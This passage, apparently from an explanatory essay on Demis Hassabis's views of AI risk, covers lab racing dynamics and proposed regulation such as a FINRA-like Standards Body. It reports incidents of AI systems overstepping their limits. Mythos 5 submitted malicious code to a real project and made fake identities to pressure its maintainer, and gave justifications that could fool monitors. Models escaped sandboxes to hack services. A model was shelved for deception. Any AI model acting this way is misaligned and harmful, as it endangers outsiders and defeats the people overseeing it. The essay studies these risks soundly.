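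So far he has been closer to the truth than those who predicted disaster, but a few weeks of evidence about cybersecurity can't settle the question for biology. Software companies can use the same model as attackers to find and fix flaws in their software, but nobody can update the human immune system that quickly.

A possible compromise is to publish capable models that lack dangerous biological knowledge. In October, the institute reported that leaving such material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable, because further training might restore what the developer had left out. In the July essay, Hassabis proposes applying the same tests to the most capable models, whether open or closed, and exempting all others.

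### Losing control of a model

AI can also do harm without anyone intending it. The AI Security Institute came across this danger in July 2026 while testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

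The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The conditions were also unusual, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the safeguards and not told the model to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve as intended. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, while the public version, Fable 5, has built-in safeguards.

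Mythos 5 had described its targets as part of the simulation, so the institute wanted to know whether it had made an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a safe simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of them, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples but attacked in the other three.

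This is some of the best evidence for Hassabis's claim that progress is outrunning understanding. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even though they gave the right answer when asked whether doing so was harmful, so a developer can't assume that a model that recognises an action as harmful will avoid it. The model's false justifications could also mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. In a separate incident that Anthropic analysed, its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

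The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it noticed that it might be in a test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training and how much from this awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In September, however, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models.

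Known incidents of this kind are still rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as serious. But one of the four dates from January 2026, and an earlier search missed it, so Anthropic could not learn from the error until it found the case in August.

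In some ways, trial and error worked in July. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then tightened its controls on internet access and began building live monitoring. Yet its staff wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" because the outcome depended on human vigilance. The result might have been different if an agent had been more persuasive or a maintainer more tired.

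### Can society restore the margin?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect organisations to slow AI's effects, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. They accept that some dangerous abilities will spread and aim to make them less harmful. Software companies can release fixes sooner, hospitals can keep backups offline, and firms that make DNA to order can check what customers request. Many of these measures also protect against attackers who do not use AI.

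The July test offers some support for this view, since ordinary code review stopped the worst attack and the institute mainly advised organisations to carry out basic security measures properly. Resilience also does not depend on predicting which model will be dangerous or on every developer obeying the same rule.

But resilience takes time and money, often from organisations that have little of either. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that Black October had strained the specialists who respond to cyberattacks. He takes this as a sign that the system was working, but it also suggests that the system has limited spare capacity. Resilience works best against harms that society can survive and repair, so it can restore much of the margin for error in cybersecurity. It could also save many lives in a severe pandemic, for example through early detection and clean indoor air, but prevention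 would still matter far more.

Developers can also make their own trial and error safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests cannot be the main means of control, because Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only during Anthropic's internal use. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and regularly renewing permission. This keeps early mistakes small, as long as the developer can still withdraw the model.

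### The public's concern

When Levin asked Hassabis about Americans' negative view of AI, he suggested privacy, state control, the size of technology companies and jobs as reasons. He also thought people in other countries might be less negative, and a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries supports this. The United States and Italy had the highest share of worried people, while the share in South Korea was 16%. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. An NBC News poll from March 2026 found that 57% of American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

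Hassabis said, "I think the public's right to be concerned", and that several aspects concerned him too. The Stanford Daily reported this as a remark about AI safety and added that he disagreed with people in the industry who call the risks overblown. In the transcript, he was answering a broader question and discussed economic and philosophical disruption as well as the technology.

Public concern is weak evidence for the margin-for-error argument. In the 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and about as many expected it to make them worse at thinking creatively. These worries are reasonable, but they concern gradual changes that society would have time to notice and discuss. Someone can share them and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

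### What "cautious optimism" recommends

Hassabis called himself a "cautious optimist" at Stanford. In July he wrote that cautious optimism is "the sensible and correct strategy" when uncertainty is large and the stakes are high. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* interpreted this as a call to build guardrails now. It also described how far experts disagree. In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence as "complete BS", and Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect".

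The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why uncertainty can justify waiting, even for someone who expects things to go well. Suppose releasing a model does 10 in good if it is safe and 100 in harm if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 5%. Releasing it immediately is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so an optimist might go ahead. But if a delay subtracts 1 and reveals for certain whether the model is safe, waiting and then releasing it only if it is safe is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 on average.

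The answer changes if the developer can correct its mistake. If it could withdraw a dangerous model and limit the harm to 10, immediate release would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and waiting would be the worse choice. On this interpretation, a cautious optimist would want more testing before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model on its own computers. They would also want more caution about biology than about most software, and little delay for specialised systems like AlphaFold that could bring large benefits at low risk. This fits Hassabis's wish that scientists had built AGI slowly in a shared institute while specialised systems supplied cures.

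The rule has two weaknesses. Hassabis has not said how large a risk would justify stopping, so two people who call themselves cautious optimists could disagree about every release. Waiting also helps only if people use the time to learn something, and tests teach them less when a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

Hassabis's optimism has depended on having enough time. In an essay, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote that "with enough time and care, human ingenuity will solve" the challenges of AI. In July 2026, Hassabis was again confident that people could reduce the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves "the time and space" to do it. He wrote that neither his field nor society as a whole was doing so, and blamed the race between companies and between countries.

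## Why does he think the labs cannot slow down on their own?

In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis describes a "double race". Companies compete in a contest that he says is "pretty life or death" for them, and countries compete too, above all the United States and China. The race between countries makes the race between companies harder to stop, because a government that could slow all its companies at once has to worry about falling behind another country.

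Levin asked whether the labs should still regulate themselves, as Hassabis had suggested for years. Hassabis replied that the labs are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which "a defector has some advantage" over a lab that takes time to make a model safer.

### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose two labs each choose between taking care and rushing. Each lab's payoff combines profit with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. If both take care, each gets 3, and if both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it captures most of the market and gets 4, while the careful lab gets 1.

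If a lab's rival is careful, the lab gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If the rival rushes, the lab gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Rushing is better by 1 either way, so both labs rush and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by being careful. Neither has to be reckless for this to happen, which fits Hassabis's remark that no lab leader wants a catastrophe. Promises to be careful don't help much, because a lab that fully trusts its rival still gains by breaking its own promise.

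A change in the payoffs does help. The table shows the original game and two variations.

| Game | If the rival takes care | If the rival rushes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Care 3, rush 4 | Care 1, rush 2 | Rush |
| Penalty of 1.5 on rushing | Care 3, rush 2.5 | Care 1, rush 0.5 | Care |
| Rushing alone is dangerous | Care 3, rush 2.5 | Care 1, rush 2 | Whatever the rival does |

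Any penalty above 1 makes care the better choice in every case, so a penalty of 1.5 is enough. The penalty could be a fine, liability for damage or the loss of a market, and no lab ever incurs it if it works.

The last row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The danger of an accident cuts the payoff for rushing alone from 4 to 2.5. A lab no longer gains by rushing when its rival is careful, but it still rushes if it expects the rival to rush. The labs may therefore both be careful or both rush, depending on what they expect of each other.

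Trust can be enough in a stag hunt, but only if it is strong. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, care is worth 3q + (1 − q) on average and rushing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so care is better only when q is above two thirds. More competitors make this harder. If a lab has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is about 66%. That is just below two thirds, so if a single rusher spoils the result, the lab does better by rushing.

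### Which game are the labs in?

Whether a lab does better by rushing against a careful rival depends on how dangerous it believes rushing is. Suppose a lone rusher has a probability d of causing a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Its expected payoff is then 4(1 − d), which falls below the 3 it would get by also being careful once d exceeds 25%. A lab leader who puts the risk at 30% is in a stag hunt, and one who puts it at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma. If they run competing labs, the second will rush and the first will have to respond.

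Racing can also be the best outcome for both competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones if there is no risk of disaster. Over a whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the accumulated risk destroys a player's winnings. Both would do better with safety only if p is above about 13%. Similarly, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) divides its model of an AI race into three regions and finds a conflict between individual and group interests in only one.

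These payoffs cover only the competitors. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an earlier model of this kind, in which only the unsafe developer bears the risk. A pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would harm people who had no stake in the race, so the public could have good reason to want a slower pace even when the labs do not.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the best-known model of such a race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assume that a disaster harms every team. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Here e is "enmity",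 or how much a team minds losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. For the follower, winning that way is worth about s − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety at or below that level. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 40%, and at 0.3 the leader can be completely safe.

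This supports Hassabis's pessimism. Enmity is high in a contest that feels like life or death, and the lead is small, since the best AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November 2026. But the theoretical model describes a single race with one winner, while real labs compete repeatedly.

Players can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. Suppose each lab takes care until the other rushes, and then rushes forever. If δ is the probability of another round, lasting care is worth 3/(1 − δ), while rushing first brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Care is better when δ is above one half. But some people expect a last round. SmarterX, an AI education company, describes the fear that a rival's lead will become insurmountable once its model begins to improve itself. A lab that believes this has little reason to protect future cooperation,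 and Hassabis's short timetable for AGI makes the problem worse.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing is against a racer's own interest because it adds to the risks, brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the labs' situation is closer to a stag hunt than Hassabis thinks. But the labs act on the payoffs they believe in, so leaders who think coming second would be ruinous will keep racing until someone changes their minds.

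### A CERN for AI

Hassabis would have preferred a shared research centre, which would avoid the dilemma because there would be no rival labs. At Stanford he imagined the best scientists there criticising each other's ideas and understanding each step before taking the next, even if that meant AGI came ten years later.

It is hard to see who would have joined a CERN for AI. Twelve European governments founded CERN in the 1950s to do physics that no company could sell, with machines that few countries could afford alone. AI research around 2010, by contrast, was cheap to start and potentially very profitable. DeepMind sold to Google in 2014, partly to get access to its computing power.

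OpenAI came closest to being a shared centre. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit that intended to share its research. In 2018 it promised that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A year later it set up a profit-making arm because donations could not cover its computing costs. A real CERN for AI would have needed government money at a time when few governments took AGI seriously.

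A ten-year delay would also have required a ban on anyone else building AGI, which Hassabis did not mention. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and outside estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at several million dollars. One ambitious start-up could therefore have restarted the race.

His claim that specialised systems could have brought benefits in the meantime is better supported. DeepMind released AlphaFold's first predictions in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so a major scientific benefit did not depend on chatbots. But AlphaFold could learn from fifty years of public laboratory data and had a clear measure of success. Few other problems in medicine have both, so the shared centre might have produced fewer systems like AlphaFold than he hopes.

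DeepMind's early safeguards did not last. When Google bought the company, its founders obtained an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. The board, which included Elon Musk, met in 2015 at the headquarters of his company SpaceX. By most accounts it never met again, and within months Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

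In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In their post announcing the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI. The episode fits his account of how the race weakens good intentions, and it shows that his own were affected too.

### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both, in effect, followed the logic of the dilemma. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main safety promise by removing from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework had allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable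 safeguards.

OpenAI then slowed down alone, which the simple dilemma does not predict. After its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, it stopped some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. The company also tightened its rules, and according to TechSpot, staff must pause an activity if they cannot rule out a possible breach within 30 minutes. In September, agents escaped again and OpenAI paused training a second time.

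Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

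Such care takes extra computing power, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* puts at 20% for OpenAI's safety monitoring. If computing power determines how fast a lab can work, a six-month project would take more than seven months. That is a serious delay when another lab can take the lead within two months.

OpenAI's two pauses are real evidence of self-restraint, but they delayed it by weeks rather than years. It released GPT-6 Astra between them and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the model it had shelved was due. The pauses also followed accidents that had embarrassed OpenAI. A lab in a stag hunt would behave this way, because rushing hurts the lab that rushes. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a lab would give up its lead because of a danger that had not yet appeared or would mostly hurt others.

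In July, more than 1,200 AI lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Axios used the same comparison as Hassabis, the prisoner's dilemma, and quoted the statement's reference to "intense competitive pressure" (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

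On September 12, Amodei called for a global slowdown. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, publicly agreed that a slower pace was needed. Two months later, Anthropic released the model that set a new capability record and beat the earlier trend. The leaders may have been entirely sincere, but they had not agreed on a limit, and people in a prisoner's dilemma carry on even when they wish everyone would slow down.

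### The November proposal and Kaplan's reply

On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there are reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that labs agree on limits that change over time, and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

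Altman and Brockman had suggested something similar in 2023, when they and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. They also raised the possibility of an agreed annual limit on the growth of frontier capability, but no such agreement followed. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the new post, called its proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as the proposal contains no number, but this time OpenAI offered a way to measure one.

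The measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it typically gives the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that they showed competitors where the company stood, but saying that he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

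Anthropic answered on December 4, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. Labs would therefore have an incentive to get more out of that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time to find better ways of training models.

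*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives good evidence that loss can miss a lot of progress. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, and a limit on loss would have missed all of it.

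Developers could also game the measure, perhaps easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would understate its abilities. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

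The exchange is modest evidence against Hassabis's pessimism, because one lab gave away useful information to its own disadvantage and its closest rival reciprocated within two weeks. It is less clear whether this makes the race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close cuts safety further. Loss curves give rivals that kind of information, whereas labs in a stag hunt need to know how careful their rivals are being.

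*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way for the labs to slow down together. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety research and making models more capable, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The labs would then shift computing power away from making models more capable. By a rough estimate, a 15% cap on that work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little on its own and would use it to set up something more durable.

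### Commercial motives and antitrust law

A slowdown would be expensive for the labs' investors. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Critics, however, accuse the labs of seeking rules to lock out open models and smaller rivals. Paul Roetzer, who heads SmarterX, thinks this ignores the evidence that the labs are truly worried about controlling their models. A leading lab could fear its own technology and also benefit from a limit that preserved its position. A lab that had fallen behind, as Google had by August, would gain time to catch up. These commercial interests are a good reason to have someone other than the labs set the limit.

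The labs may also be breaking the law if they agree among themselves to slow down. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They object only to an agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing down on its own.

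Four executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement, and US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A binding limit between the labs would be much riskier legally. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A lab that defended a joint limit on the grounds that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

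The law therefore allows a lab to slow down alone and fall behind its rivals, but creates legal risk for labs that agree to slow down together. Pachocki's plan partly avoids that risk because each lab would adopt the limits individually, but then no lab could hold another to them. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and asked the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Hassabis's July plan would go further by allowing a federally overseen body to coordinate a slowdown.

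## What kind of regulation did he ask for, and what has come of it?

Hassabis wants government to put pressure on the labs that they cannot put on each other, but he distrusts ordinary legislation. At Stanford he asked for adaptable rules informed by the leading labs and, according to The Stanford Daily, for periodic independent evaluations alongside the existing rules for AI in fields such as driving and medicine. His plan came out seven weeks later, on July 14. By December the US government had taken up the voluntary part of the plan, but the organisation at the plan's centre almost certainly did not exist.

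### Why a two-year-old rule would miss

Recent events support Hassabis's view, in McDowell's transcript, that a two-year-old rule is "ancient history". In May 2024, lawmakers mostly identified powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act set 10^25 as the threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from spending longer on each answer, something a training threshold does not measure. A rule about what chatbots say would also have done little about agents, which Hassabis thought had become useful only in 2026.

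But only the technical details went out of date. A duty to report serious accidents or compensate victims does not depend on how a model works, so it would have been as useful in 2026 as in 2024. Lawmakers can also write a lasting duty into law and let an agency set the numbers. Since 1977, the US Clean Air Act has required regulators to review their limits on common pollutants every five years, without a new law each time. Hassabis's objection is therefore a good one against fixed technical rules, but not against regulation in general. His own plan would create a permanent institution that keeps changing the tests.

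### The plan of July 14

Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body, a private organisation under federal oversight, to test the most capable models before release. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as a Frontier Model, and its developer as a Frontier Lab.
2. Labs voluntarily share each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangerous abilities, and look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
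3. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
4. After release, labs work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with the labs for staff. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests that affect national security. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should make up most of the board. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, serving alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would also encourage labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and fund enough safety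 research.

To keep the rules from going out of date, he proposed that the body update the tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy. Epoch AI measured a rate of improvement of 14 points a year on its capability index. At that rate, the best model improves by 28 points in two years but by 3.5 in a quarter.

The labs would help write the first tests, which Hassabis acknowledges is a problem. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, deliberately or not, and a good score then no longer shows that the model is safe. He wants the body to "eventually" write its own tests and keep them from the labs, but he set no date for this. Unless that happened before the third step, companies would be helping to write the tests they had to pass to sell their products.

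The threshold also needs more thought. Benchmarks can identify a capable model that used too little computing power to reach a threshold based on computing. But if the body kept raising the benchmark threshold as the best models improved, it would exempt models that were still dangerous but no longer the best. For example, if the threshold had covered only the last six months of progress, the developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could have skipped the tests in October, even though the model is good at hacking. A threshold fixed at a dangerous level of ability would still cover such models, but over time it would apply to more and more small developers. The essay leaves the choice to the body.

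Tests before release also come too late for some accidents, because labs use their models internally first. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was working in a sealed-off test environment and had been told to post a result on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding flaws in the environment, then used them to get out and post the result. A review in the last 30 days before release could not have prevented this. The body would have to inspect models during development, which would be much more intrusive than anything proposed in the essay.

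### How FINRA works

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms, and nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. It writes rules, inspects its members, fines those that break the rules and can bar people from the industry. Members' fees fund most of this work.

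FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the SEC as outsourcing its oversight of brokers, but the SEC keeps control at each stage. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change a rule, and the public can comment first. A broker who objects to a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can punish it for failing to enforce the rules.

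This supervision could solve the antitrust problem labs face when they agree among themselves to slow down. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members jointly fix their commission rates because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. If Congress gave an agency similar power over a slowdown, the labs might get the same protection. A voluntary organisation without such a law would have a much weaker claim to it.

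Supervision also takes time, and the plan depends on speed. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a proposed rule. If the Standards Body needed such approval for each new test, it could not update its tests every quarter, so Congress would have to let it change them without approval. The courts may also limit what a private body can do alone. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Standards Body would probably need a similar review before it could keep a lab out of the US market.

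### Who pays the inspector?

Critics of the plan mostly worry that the labs would control an organisation they paid for, and FINRA's record gives that worry some support. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting brokerage firms ahead of the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.

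In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted" to warn investors, it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting examined that year and thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, based on public records of complaints and of brokers who had come from expelled firms. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it may have an interest in finding fault, and another analyst might count fewer. But FINRA was at least slow to use its new power.

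The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the plan with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the risky securities they created. If one agency was too strict, a bank could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to give generous ratings.

A single Standards Body would remove part of that incentive, because a lab could not take its model to a more lenient assessor. But Hassabis also wants the body to encourage private auditors to help with the assessments. If each lab could choose its own auditor, it could again look for a lenient one.

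There is good evidence for a remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Industry could still fund the audits, as long as the factories had no say in who got the money. Rechecking would be more difficult for AI, because a model is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, but the Standards Body could easily copy the rest.

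The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, recommending that labs pay only for shared testing equipment and that no industry money go towards deciding what "safe" means. It also notes that FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from industry, a safeguard that Hassabis's independent majority would copy. Even so, the public members' interests can shift over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

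Independent experts may also be hard to find, because most people who can test frontier models work in industry. The US government has already had this problem at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to run the centre, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. If past work for a lab disqualifies candidates, an independent board will have few to choose from.

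### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

The essay doesn't contain such a roadmap. It says that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests work, but it sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone to decide whether the tests work. Until there are formal rules, labs still face the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that holds back a model for 30 days could lose customers to one that skips the review. The loss would be small, though, if the review ran alongside the lab's own tests.

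America's electricity industry shows how long a voluntary stage can last. After a huge blackout in 1965, power companies founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which wrote voluntary standards for the grid. In August 2003, another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of those standards. Congress authorised compulsory standards in 2005, and they took effect in 2007, nearly forty years after the organisation began.

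This history mostly supports Bengio, since the companies obeyed voluntary rules unreliably and the law changed only after a disaster. But Hassabis could reply that the government was able to make many standards binding within two years because an organisation had already written them. That organisation is also a counterexample to Kahn's statement that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate power to self-regulatory organisations, because a federal energy regulator supervises it.

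Anthropic's Dario Amodei would skip the voluntary stage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes his proposal as an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. Sam Altman proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and want to leave ordinary AI products alone. Amodei and Hassabis disagree mainly about whether the government should make the final decision on a release, and how soon anyone should be able to block one.

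Whether it is wise to block models from the first day depends on how accurate the tests are and how bad a mistake could be. Suppose labs submit 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and an early test catches 9 of those but also wrongly flags 38 of the 190 safe ones. About four in five of the blocked models would then be harmless, which is a good reason to improve the test before making it compulsory. But if each wrong block does 1 unit of harm through lost time and each dangerous release does 100, blocking prevents 900 units of harm and causes 38. If people could repair most of the damage, so that a dangerous release did only 4 units of harm, blocking would prevent 36 and cause 38.

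On these figures, Amodei is right about dangers such as engineered pathogens, and Hassabis is right about harm that people can quickly repair. A regulator could combine their approaches by blocking, from the start, any model that fails a biological test and keeping other tests voluntary until those tests improve.

An agency would not escape the labs' influence either. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they had the expertise. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

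### The burden on open developers

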